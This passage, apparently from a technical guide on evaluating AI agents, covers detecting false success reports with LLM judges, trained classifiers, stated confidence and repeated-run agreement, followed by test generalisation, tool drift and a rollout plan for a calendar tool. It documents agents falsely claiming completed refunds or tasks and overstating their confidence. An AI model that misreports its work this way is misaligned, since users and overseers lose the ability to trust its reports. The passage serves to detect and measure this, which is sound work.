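A language model that judges whether the agent completed the task is easy to set up because it needs no training examples or access to the system. Each verdict requires a model call and, according to Advani, takes about four seconds.

Advani tested five judges on τ²-bench runs: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. One prompt gave the judge a checklist, another told it to go through the run turn by turn, and others removed the agent's last message or everything the agent had written. The best combination, Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the agent's last message removed, separated false successes from true ones with an AUROC of only 0.64. Three of the judges also received the full task specification, including the expected actions, and still scored only 0.53 to 0.63.

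Judges miss false successes partly because of the agent's assured wording. "Your refund has been processed" reads the same whether or not there is a refund, and a judge that has only the text tends to believe it. Advani compared judges' scores for two kinds of failed run: false successes, where the agent claimed to have succeeded, and honest failures, where it admitted failing. When one of each was picked at random, the judges rated the honest failure as the more likely failure 70% to 82% of the time. A judge should use an agent's admission as good evidence that it failed, but should not treat an agent's assurance as equally good evidence that it succeeded.

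In a small experiment, GPT-4o rewrote only the last messages of honest failures so that they claimed success. Two judges each changed their verdict in 11 of 45 cases. Removing the last message raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's AUROC only from 0.58 to 0.64, so the judges must have had other difficulties too. In Claude Code's auto mode, the model that approves actions sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's own text, which might persuade it, according to a summary by gu-log (2026) of Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

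Advani also reports that judges scored at most 0.54 on AppWorld, but this is weak evidence of how well they work. The prompt asked whether the agent had completed its task, and all 200 runs in that test had failed. A judge that correctly answered no every time, with the same confidence, would score 0.5.

FaithDetector also uses a language model to read text, but it did far better than these judges. Its model is much newer, and it checks whether the log supports each claim rather than whether the whole task succeeded. Coding logs may also contain more direct evidence, such as a directory listing that contradicts a count. The results differ too much to show which of these matters most, but Advani's 0.65 is probably not the limit for current models. A team that wants to use a judge should first test it on runs whose outcomes the team already knows from state checks.

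### A trained classifier

Advani's alternative to a judge is a much simpler program that counts the words and word pairs in each run and learns from labelled examples which ones go with false success. It takes about a millisecond per run. Phrases that lead a judge to accept a run as successful, such as "has been" and "refund of", are among the program's most useful predictors because it has learned from actual outcomes how often claims containing them are false.

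The classifier's AUROC was 0.94 when the test runs came from the same tasks as the training runs. On new tasks, the AUROC was 0.83, and a neural network with 184 million parameters did no better.

On AppWorld, the classifier used only the sequence of API calls and separated false successes from honest failures with an AUROC of 0.95 on new tasks. Agents that falsely claimed success had often read many records, changed nothing and then reported that they were done. But reading the status the agent wrote is enough to tell a false success from an honest failure. A monitor has to separate false successes from true ones, and this result does not show how well the method would do that.

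The τ²-bench classifier does address that problem, and it could greatly reduce the number of runs a person has to read. Suppose an agent appears to have succeeded in 1,000 runs, but 70 of these are false successes, about the same share as in Advani's data. At the classifier's published rates, a person who reads the 100 runs with the highest scores would find about 50 of the false successes and miss about 20. The other 50 or so runs they read would be real successes. Reading 200 runs would find about 62 of the false successes.

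Advani compares this with the best judge, which caught only 13% of false successes when it flagged the top 10% of runs, although 58% of its flags were correct. The two sets of figures seem to come from runs with very different shares of false successes. In 1,000 runs, the judge would flag 100 and be right about 58. If those 58 are 13% of all the false successes, there must be about 450 in total. The same calculation for the classifier gives about 70. With 450 false successes, even a perfect judge could find only 22% of them with 100 flags, and random flags would be correct 45% of the time. So the judge's higher precision (58% against the classifier's 50%) does not show that it is the better detector, and its 13% recall is not as poor as it looks.

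A fairer comparison applies the judge's published error rates to the mixture with 70 false successes. The classifier's recall also needs adjusting, because 72% is the recall expected from an AUROC of 0.94, which it achieved on familiar tasks. The second row below estimates its recall on new tasks from its AUROC of 0.83, assuming that the scores of true and false successes follow normal distributions with equal variance.

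| Method, flagging 100 of 1,000 runs | False successes caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Classifier, published figures | 50 | 20 | 50 |
| Classifier on new tasks, estimated | 32 | 38 | 68 |
| Best judge, recalculated | 11 | 59 | 89 |
| Random choice | 7 | 63 | 93 |

Another problem with the classifier's rows is that telecom supplied 44% of the true successes and only 2% of the false ones, so a program could do fairly well just by recognising a conversation about phones. A rule that ranked every airline and retail run as more likely to be a false success than every telecom run would have an AUROC of 0.71. Recognising the topic would not help a company whose agent handles only one kind of request.

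Despite all this, the classifier is probably still better than those judges. On the judges' own set of runs, which Advani balanced across domains, it had an AUROC of 0.83 against 0.64 for the best judge. AUROC doesn't depend on the share of false successes, so the comparison is fair as long as the classifier had not trained on those runs. The claim that it finds four to eight times as many false successes is much less certain.

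The main difficulty with a classifier is getting labelled examples, which have to come from runs with state checks. A classifier trained on one domain does worse in another, so a team can't simply reuse one from a different domain.

### The agent's stated confidence

Asking an agent how sure it is takes almost no extra compute, but the answers are usually too high. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 programming tasks. For each solution, a second copy of the model that wrote it inspected the code without running it and estimated the chance that it was correct. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) asked web research agents for their confidence at every step.

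| Model and task | Confidence at the end | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.2-Codex, programming | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, programming | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, programming | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |
| Five open-weight models, web research | 65% | 31% | 0.85 |

Other 2026 studies found the same bias. In *Blind Spots*, three models estimated their chances of success before starting command-line tasks, and the estimates were too high by 13 to 41 percentage points. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, GPT-5.1 was overconfident on all five benchmarks. The average gap between its confidence and success was 24 to 66 points, depending on the benchmark and the method.

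A confidence estimate that is always too high can still be useful if it is lower for failures than for successes. The web research agents were about as overconfident as the others, but their confidence tended to be lower on runs that failed. When Li and colleagues treated any final confidence below 90% as a warning, they caught 76% of the failures, and 88% of the warnings were correct. That precision depends partly on the agents' failure rate, which was 62%. The tester has to choose the threshold using runs with known outcomes, because "90% sure" means something different for each agent.

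The timing of a confidence estimate also matters. Halfway through a run, the research agents' confidence had an AUROC of no more than 0.60. They often switched to another line of search, so an early estimate referred to a plan they later dropped.

It is less clear why final confidence worked so well for the research agents and so badly for the programming reviewers. The kind of task can't be the whole explanation, since Li and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.87 for three models on command-line tasks. Confidence may have worked better on those tasks because the agents had seen the results of their own commands, while Kaddour and colleagues' reviewers saw only a plausible piece of code. The models and prompts also differed, and nobody has tested these explanations against each other.

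Telling the reviewer to look for bugs can help a little. When Kaddour and colleagues tried this, the AUROC for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 0.55 to 0.64, though with 100 tasks this could be chance. GPT-5.2-Codex became less confident about both good and bad code, which improved its average estimate but not its ability to rank good code above bad. The cost per task rose from $0.23 to $0.52.

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes training a small agent by rewarding it when its stated confidence matched the outcome. The agent became better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but not at recognising which of several attempts at the same task would fail. A company could use such estimates to pass difficult requests to a person, but not to choose the best of several answers to the same request.

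For the mailbox count, none of this would help much, because nothing in the tool's reply gives the agent a reason for doubt.

### Agreement between repeated runs

If an agent gives different answers to the same question, at least one of them is wrong. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, Mehta (2026) ran four models ten times each on 200 questions that required looking up several facts. Measures of disagreement detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.78. On a subset of the questions, disagreement had an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.74, while stated confidence had 0.48 to 0.55, and disagreement did better for all three models compared.

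A practical check is to run the agent three times and accept its answer only if all three runs agree. For three of the four models, this raised accuracy on accepted answers to 87% or 88%, compared with 74% to 82% for a single run. But the agent answered only 54% to 62% of the questions, at three times the cost. The fourth model, Gemini 3 Pro, gained only about one percentage point. Taking a majority vote without rejecting any answers added at most two points for any model.

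Checking whether repeated runs agree doesn't catch a mistake the agent makes every time. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon* (2026), agents answered 94 questions repeatedly. On 21 of them, the agents were right in at most a fifth of the runs but gave the same answer in at least 60%. This may become more of a problem as models become more consistent. In Mehta's experiment, 61% of the errors by Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most consistent model, came from questions it consistently got wrong, compared with 25% for Llama 3.1 70B, the least consistent.

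Li and colleagues also measured agreement, over eight runs per question, but their ranking differed from Mehta's. Stated confidence beat agreement on both web research benchmarks, while agreement was better on a set of expert-level questions. The better measure therefore depends on the agent and the task, and testers can compare both on the same runs.

Repeated runs are also impractical for many actions. Three runs of a refund request could send three refunds unless each run has its own copy of the records, so the method mainly suits questions the agent can answer just by reading data. Repeating a run can't detect a faulty tool that gives the same wrong count every time.

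### Which checks to use first

Direct checks should come first wherever someone can query the system. For actions, this means reading the result back after every change, even when the tool reported success, and testing it against a rule based on the user's request. For counts, it means checking, for example, that the parts add up to the whole. If a check fails, the harness should stop the agent from reporting success.

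Next, code should compare the report with the log in every run, since this takes little compute and needs no access to the service. Having a model check each claim is worth the expense for reports that people will act on without checking further. The status line described earlier also takes little work to add, and it helps an agent report that a tool returned nothing usable.

Statistical flags are for results that the team can't check directly, such as a payment made through a service that offers no way to look it up. If the team has labelled runs from the same service, it can train a classifier and compare it with a judge and with the agent's final confidence. For an important question that only requires reading, running the agent three times may be worth the money. A flag shows only that a run deserves attention, so the reviewer needs another way to check what happened, such as a bank statement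 or a call to the customer.

That person should also read some runs that nobody flagged. In the example with 1,000 runs, the 900 unflagged ones still contain 20 false successes by the published figures, or about 38 if the tasks are new. A random sample of 50 would contain one or two on average, which is too few for a precise estimate. But by sampling 50 every week, the team could tell within a few months whether the detector is missing more than they expected, and they could use each false success they find as a new training example.

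## How far a test result can be generalised

If the mailbox assistant passes its tests, the results show how one model behaved in one harness, with one set of tools, on the days of the tests. Before relying on them, the company has to judge how well they predict the assistant's behaviour on another run, with a new tool or after a software update.

### Repeated runs of the same task

Agents often give different results for the same request, even when every tool works. Kraishan compared pairs of fault-free runs by the same model on the same task, and the two runs ended with identical records only 63.3% of the time. The rate ranged from 84.4% for the most consistent of the six models to 41.7% for three others.

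Different records don't always mean a failure, since an agent could book a meeting at either of two suitable times. A tester who treats a single clean run as the standard will therefore blame injected faults for differences that would have occurred anyway. Kraishan's agents matched a clean run 59.6% of the time after a timeout, but clean runs matched each other only 63.3% of the time.

The model's temperature controls how randomly it picks each word, but setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove this variation. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran coding agents ten times on each of 500 tasks. The overall score differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst rounds, depending on the agent, and temperature zero didn't help. Small numerical differences in how the provider's computers run the model can change an early word, and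 the runs then diverge. A two-point gain from a new prompt in a single round may therefore be luck.

Suppose an agent succeeds at a task in 90% of runs, and the runs are independent. Over eight runs, there are two quite different ways to report this:

- The chance that at least one run succeeds, called pass@8, is 1 − 0.1⁸, or almost exactly 100%.
- The chance that all eight succeed, called pass^8, is 0.9⁸, or 43%.

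Pass@k is useful when a check filters out failed attempts, as a test suite does for a coding agent. An assistant that sends email gets one attempt per request, and its user needs every attempt to work, so pass^k is the better measure.

To estimate pass^k for a task, the tester calculates what fraction of the possible groups of k runs contain only successes. If an agent succeeds in four runs out of five, four of the ten possible groups of three runs contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^3 is 40%. The tester then averages the estimates across all tasks.

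Raising the overall success rate to the power of k would give the wrong value for pass^k, because tasks differ in difficulty. An agent that always passes nine tasks and always fails a tenth averages 90%, and its pass^8 is also 90%, not 43%. This agent is also much easier to manage than one that fails unpredictably, because the company can repair or forbid the one task that fails.

Real agents fall between these extremes. One agent in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of tasks in a single run, 52.9% in at least one of five runs, and 15.5% in all five. If every task had been equally hard for it, the last two figures would have been about 88% and 0.5%.

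### What a run without failures shows

If an agent's true failure rate is f, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record at least 5% of the time is roughly 3 ÷ n:

| Runs without a failure | The true failure rate is probably below (95% confidence) |
|---:|---:|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Thirty clean runs are weak evidence that an agent that can delete mail is reliable. Even after 300 clean runs, the true failure rate could be just under 1%, which would mean almost two failures a day at 200 requests a day.

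The table assumes that every run is a fresh sample of the work the agent will do. If a tester runs ten tasks 30 times each, the 1% limit applies only to the average over those ten tasks. The tester has only ten examples from which to judge how the agent handles other requests. Suppose the agent always failed a quarter of the kinds of request that employees make. Ten tasks picked at random would include none of those kinds about 6% of the time.

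Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give a formula that separates the two sources of uncertainty:

variance of the average score = (variance between tasks + average variance between runs of a task ÷ runs per task) ÷ number of tasks

More runs per task shrink only the part that comes from differences between runs. As an invented example, suppose success rates average 90% and have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points between tasks. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured average and the true one, would be:

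| Tasks | Runs of each | Total runs | Standard error |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 1.7 points |
| 60 | 5 | 300 | 2.9 points |
| 10 | 30 | 300 | 6.5 points |
| 10 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 6.3 points |

In this example, 300 runs of ten tasks give about as much information about the agent's general success rate as single runs of 22 different tasks. For a fixed budget, more tasks are better than more repeats, although the tester needs a few repeats to estimate pass^k.

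The formula also assumes that the tasks are a random sample of real requests. Tasks that a developer makes up rarely meet this condition, and Milletarì and Kundu point out that extra attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix. A random sample of employees' actual requests, with private details removed, is a better source. Runs can also fail together. If all 300 take place on one afternoon, they provide little evidence about what happens during an outage or at the end of the month.

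### From one tool to another

If the company now wants to add a calendar, it can reuse some of its earlier work, because the calendar tool will share the model, harness, prompt and logging with the mailbox tool. Taraghi and colleagues trace faults in MCP systems to three sources: the development kits for building servers, the language model, and the server's own code. A fault in the Gmail wrapper's paging code affects only Gmail, but a fault in a development kit or the model can affect every tool that depends on it. Repairing a shared fault can therefore help all of those tools.

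| Part of the system | What to do for a new tool |
|---|---|
| Parsing of tool calls, step limits, removal of passwords from logs | Rerun the existing tests |
| Stop control | Rehearse it once with the new tool |
| Limit on the length of tool results | Test with the new tool's longest results |
| Model's choice of tools and arguments | Write new tasks and rerun some old ones |
| Prompt rules about reporting failures | Inject the new tool's own failures |
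| Paging, filters, date rules and defaults | Test from the beginning |
| Meaning of each field | Test from the beginning |
| Permissions | Test from the beginning |
| Effects of each change to the records | Write new state checks |

Shared code can still behave differently with a new tool. If the harness passes only 6,000 characters of a result to the model, that might be enough for 80 short lines about emails but only 20 calendar events with their guest lists. A test with the email tool therefore doesn't show that the limit is high enough for the calendar tool.

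Earlier results from other tools are mostly useful as a list of things to check when testing the parts specific to one tool. In the ToolUniverse audit, for example, one wrapper left out records and another left out quality scores. A tester who has found a paging fault in Gmail should look for one in the calendar, but correct paging in Gmail is no evidence that the calendar's paging is correct.

Results about prompts generalise partly. The status line that made models report failed lookups also worked with the prompts of three agent frameworks, but less well, so a team that reuses it should measure its effect again.

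### Moving a detector to new models and new work

Advani's result for a classifier of false successes generalises in one respect but not in another. To see whether the classifier would work on an unfamiliar model, Advani trained it on the runs of seven model families and tested it on the eighth, then repeated this for each family. The AUROC averaged about 0.91 and was lowest for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, at 0.85.

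When Advani trained the classifier on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, the AUROC was only 0.67 to 0.70. The wording that goes with a false success differs between airline and retail conversations, and removing the names of particular things from the text didn't help.

The AUROC of 0.91 is probably too optimistic for a company that replaces its model. In these tests, the classifier had not seen the model before, but it had seen other models do the same tasks. On new tasks with familiar models, the AUROC was about 0.83. A company usually gets new requests along with its new model. In the test closest to that situation, Advani trained the classifier on 2024 models doing τ-bench tasks and tried it on newer models doing τ²-bench tasks, and the AUROC was only 0.68 to 0.73.

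A few labelled examples from the new domain help a lot, but only with the simpler kind of classifier:

| Labelled examples of each class from the new domain | Simple linear classifier | Classifier built from decision trees |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| 10 | 0.74 | 0.57 |
| 25 | 0.76 | 0.54 |
| 50 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.83 | 0.54 |

The linear classifier improved steadily, while the decision trees got worse until they were hardly better than guessing. Advani suggests the trees fitted the few new examples too closely. A team that chose the trees because they did slightly better on familiar data would have had the wrong method for a new domain.

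Collecting fifty to a hundred examples of each class can take a lot of checking, because false successes are uncommon. If 7% of apparent successes are false, as in Advani's data, a team would have to check about 700 apparently successful runs to find 50 false ones and about 1,400 to find 100. The team can find them faster by concentrating on difficult tasks, but the share of false successes will then be higher than in normal use, so it will have to set the alarm threshold on a sample closer to normal use.

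### Changing the model or the harness

In *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) measured how much agents' results depend on the model and how much on the harness. They ran 19 models on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records, using five harnesses and three settings for reasoning effort. They made three attempts at each combination, leaving out one pairing, for a total of 84,600 attempts. An attempt passed only if it met every requirement for correctness and safety.

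For the 18 models tested in all five harnesses, the typical gap between the best and worst pass rates was:

| What varied | All 18 models | The five highest-scoring models |
|---|---:|---:|
| Model, in the same harness | 47.9 points | 7.9 points |
| Harness, with the same model | 8.3 points | 9.6 points |

Across the whole range of models, from 62.5% for GPT-6 Astra to 18.8% for GPT-6 Luna, the choice of model therefore matters far more than the choice of harness. For a team choosing among the best models, the harness may matter about as much as the model. Koc and colleagues warn against treating this as a rule, because picking the five top scorers makes the gap between models small. Chance also accounts for some of the gap between harnesses.

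Pi, the harness with the highest average, was only 2.5 points ahead of Codex, the one with the lowest. But individual models did much better in some harnesses than in others. GPT-6.1 Sol passed 64.7% of attempts in Hermes and 53.2% in Claude Code, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 did best in Claude Code. A harness that works well with the company's current model may therefore be a poor choice for its next one. We can't tell from this comparison why a model does better in one harness than another, because each harness has its own prompt, tools and software.

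The effort setting can affect a score more than the harness does. GPT-6.2 Astra's pass rate rose from 50.5% at the lowest setting to 66.4% at the highest, while Gemini 4 Carbon's fell from 60.4% to 56.3%. A test report that names only the model therefore omits a setting that can change the score by about 16 points.

The score also depends on what counts as a pass. In the restaurant task, 828 of 846 attempts chose the right restaurant, but only 220 passed. The others failed mostly because they didn't name all the files that supported the choice. An employee who only needs the right restaurant would consider the agent very reliable, but an auditor who has to trace the decision would not. Testers should read a few of the scoring rules before applying a published pass rate to their own work.

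### How often tools change

In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined 9,273 published versions of 515 MCP servers. Between the first version and the latest, developers had changed 32.5% of the original tools and removed 22.1%. The researchers also checked remote servers every week, and the share that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks.

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, found slower change in the official MCP registry, a public list of servers. Within 30 days, 11.9% of entries changed, and within 89 days about 19% did. The most active 5% of servers produced 61% of the changes, while three quarters of those observed often enough never changed. These figures are compatible with the higher ones from Liu and colleagues, who tracked the tools themselves over each server's whole history. Bharti tracked short registry entries for three months,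 and a tool can change completely while its registry entry stays the same.

The protocol changes too. A revision of MCP on 28 July 2026 removed the opening exchange in which client and server agreed on a version. For *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) contacted the same 1,000 remote servers in October and November. In November, 400 of the 549 servers whose version they could identify still responded only to the old protocol, so a client that no longer supported it could not have used them. The number of unreachable servers rose from 40 to 119 between the two months. The researchers contacted each server only once a month, so some of these may have been down only briefly.

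Changes to tools can make agents perform worse even if the tools still work. Liu and colleagues had a language model revise 123 servers in ways that real developers do, while keeping the original functions intact. After five rounds of changes, GPT-5.4's average score for completing tasks fell from 7.23 to 6.24 out of 10, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 7.15 to 6.77. Adding a tool lowered scores the most, by almost one point, and rewriting a tool's description lowered them by 0.81. Removing tools or arguments made little difference.

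In one example, an agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai. The original tool accepted city names and returned every train. A revised description of one argument added that the agent could get station codes from another tool. The agent got the codes, searched only one pair of stations and missed the other trains. The code still accepted city names, so a unit test of the old behaviour would have passed.

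These drops were measured using simulated changes and scores assigned by a language model. Liu and colleagues also tested GPT-5.4 on 50 real older versions of tools, where it scored 6.63, compared with 7.56 on the current versions. They present this as confirmation, but GPT-5.4 scored lower on the older tools. This shows that an agent's results depend on the version of the tool, not that updates usually make agents worse.

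### When to test again

The easiest precaution is to save a hash of every tool definition. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes whenever the text does. The harness can compare the hashes each time it connects and alert the team to any difference. Bharti recommends doing this and also regularly checking every server. Rechecking only the servers that changed most in the past would have missed about 80% of later description changes, even among servers already on the list.

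A team should compare the full list of tools that its own agent receives. Wang and colleagues explain that, under the revised protocol, a server can offer different tools depending on the capabilities the client declares. An update to the company's own software could therefore change the list even if the server stays the same.

| What changed | What to run again |
|---|---|
| A tool's description or arguments, or the list of tools | Live tasks with that tool and a sample of the others |
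| The wrapper or the service's API | Unit tests, record counts and state checks for that tool |
| The model, effort setting, prompt or harness | Live tasks with every tool, and the injected faults |
| The account's permissions | Attempts at allowed and forbidden actions |
| Nothing that anyone knows of | A small live run on a schedule |

The scheduled run is necessary because a service can change its behaviour without changing any definition. If Gmail lowered its maximum page size, every hash would stay the same. If the lower limit made the wrapper lose any of 240 known messages in a test account, a nightly script that searches for them would catch the problem. The script can call the wrapper directly, so it costs almost nothing to run.

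When the model changes, the team can keep its counts from the wrapper, because the same call will still return the same records. But a new model may make calls that the old one never did, such as a search that covers a whole year, so the team should check the new logs for arguments it hasn't tested.

To judge whether a change did harm, the team should compare results task by task. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) does this with McNemar's test, which counts only the tasks that an agent solved every time under one set-up but not under the other. Suppose that after an update, eight tasks lost their perfect record and one gained it. If the update had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so the update probably did harm. A split at least as uneven as four to one would occur by chance 38% of the time, so the team would need to test more tasks.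 The paper also compares the number of successes on each task, which can show when a task has dropped from two successes in three to none.

### A plan for adding a calendar

Suppose the company has 50 email tasks, each with three recent recorded runs, and wants the assistant to also search, create, move and delete calendar events. The numbers below are a reasonable starting point for a small team.

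1. **Fix the set-up.** The tester records the versions of the model and the harness, the effort setting, the prompt and the hashes of all tool definitions. The calendar tool should be the only change, because otherwise nobody will know what caused a difference.

2. **Write down the calendar's rules.** The tester answers a list of questions from the documentation. How many events does a page hold? Does a weekly meeting count as one event or as many? Does a search include cancelled events? Which time zone applies if the request doesn't give one? Does moving an event send a message to the guests?

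3. **Test the tool without the model.** A script fills a test calendar and calls the wrapper directly. The tester repeats the mailbox checks of page limits, dates and identifiers, and adds a weekly meeting that continues through a clock change. The tester also checks that the harness doesn't cut long results and that the wrapper refuses to edit a colleague's calendar.

4. **Test the checker.** The tester tries the new state checks on correct and incorrect changes made by hand.

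5. **Run the agent.** The team decides beforehand which results would stop the release, such as a single deletion that nobody asked for. It then runs these tests in the test accounts:

| Test | Tasks | Runs of each | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Calendar requests | 60 | 5 | 300 |
| Requests that need both email and calendar | 20 | 5 | 100 |
| Ten calendar tasks with six different faults | 60 | 1 | 60 |
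| The old email tasks, with the calendar tool available | 50 | 3 | 150 |
| Total | | | 610 |

Doing 610 runs would cost about $116 with GPT-6.1 Sol or $671 with GPT-6 Astra, based on ShellBench's estimated costs per attempt. A company's costs may differ because its own tasks may be shorter or longer.

If the agent passes all 300 calendar runs, its average failure rate on those 60 tasks is probably below 1%. If the tasks are also a fair sample of what employees will ask, the agent probably fails every time on no more than 5% of the kinds of request they make. It is more likely that a few runs will fail, and the tester will have to check the logs to find out whether the tool or the model was responsible.

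The faults tested should include a timeout after the calendar has saved a new event. Requests that need both email and the calendar test abilities that separate tasks for each tool don't cover, such as taking a time from a client's email and booking it in the right time zone.

After adding a calendar tool, the team reruns the email tasks because a longer list of tools can lead the model to choose the wrong one. If the assistant now searches the calendar when an employee asks about messages, the tester can make the two tools' descriptions more distinct and run the tasks again. If the recorded email runs are from before a model update, the team needs another 150 runs without the calendar tool for a fair comparison.

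6. **Release it in stages.** On real calendars, the assistant starts with read-only access, then proposes changes for an employee to approve, and finally makes changes on its own, leaving events with guests until last. The harness reads every change back.

7. **Keep checking.** The nightly script now also searches for a known set of calendar events. The company shouldn't use its email classifier to judge calendar work until it has tested the classifier on labelled calendar runs. The approval stage can supply some of the labels if employees record which proposals were wrong, but only a state check can show whether the assistant carried out an approved change correctly.
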